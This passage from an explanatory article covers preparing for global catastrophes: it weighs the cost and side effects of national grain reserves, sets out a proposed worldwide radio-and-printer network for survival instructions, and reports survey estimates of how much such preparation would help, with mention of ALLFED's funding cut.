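Switzerland and Finland have food stocks that would help a great deal after a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher is a little unfair in saying that no state has acted on research into feeding people after one. But a stockpile is only part of a plan. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of resilience, and Gruetzemacher says the public can't tell whether its plans would still work after a national loss of infrastructure.

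A modest reserve is cheap. To give each of Britain's roughly 69 million people 2,100 kcal of wheat a day for 90 days, the government would need about 3.9 million tonnes. At the current American farm price, that would cost about $900 million, or $13 a person, plus the cost of storing the grain and replacing it as it ages. If every country did this at once, they would need about 470 million tonnes, far more than the 276 million that USDA expects the world to have in stock at the end of the season. Prices would soar and poor people would go hungry, so countries would have to build their reserves gradually. Denkenberger and colleagues oppose storing several years' food for much the same reason.

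The researchers propose setting up ten radio stations that could reach across oceans, and 4,000 receivers with printers and backup power, so that 80% of people would live within a day's journey of a receiver. The receivers would print instructions for finding safe water, keeping warm and making farm tools. The researchers would first test these instructions on people with no training. The proposal would cost about $30 million for the whole world, while protecting the American grid alone from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would cost about $20 billion.

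Nobody knows how well this would work. Denkenberger and colleagues polled people at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. The answers implied that spending $30 million on preparation would reduce the long-term damage from a global loss of industry by 40% on average. Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers, estimated a 3% reduction. ALLFED, which says it is the only organisation working solely on catastrophic failures of the food system, would do part of the work. In 2025 it had to halve its budget after a major funder cut its support.
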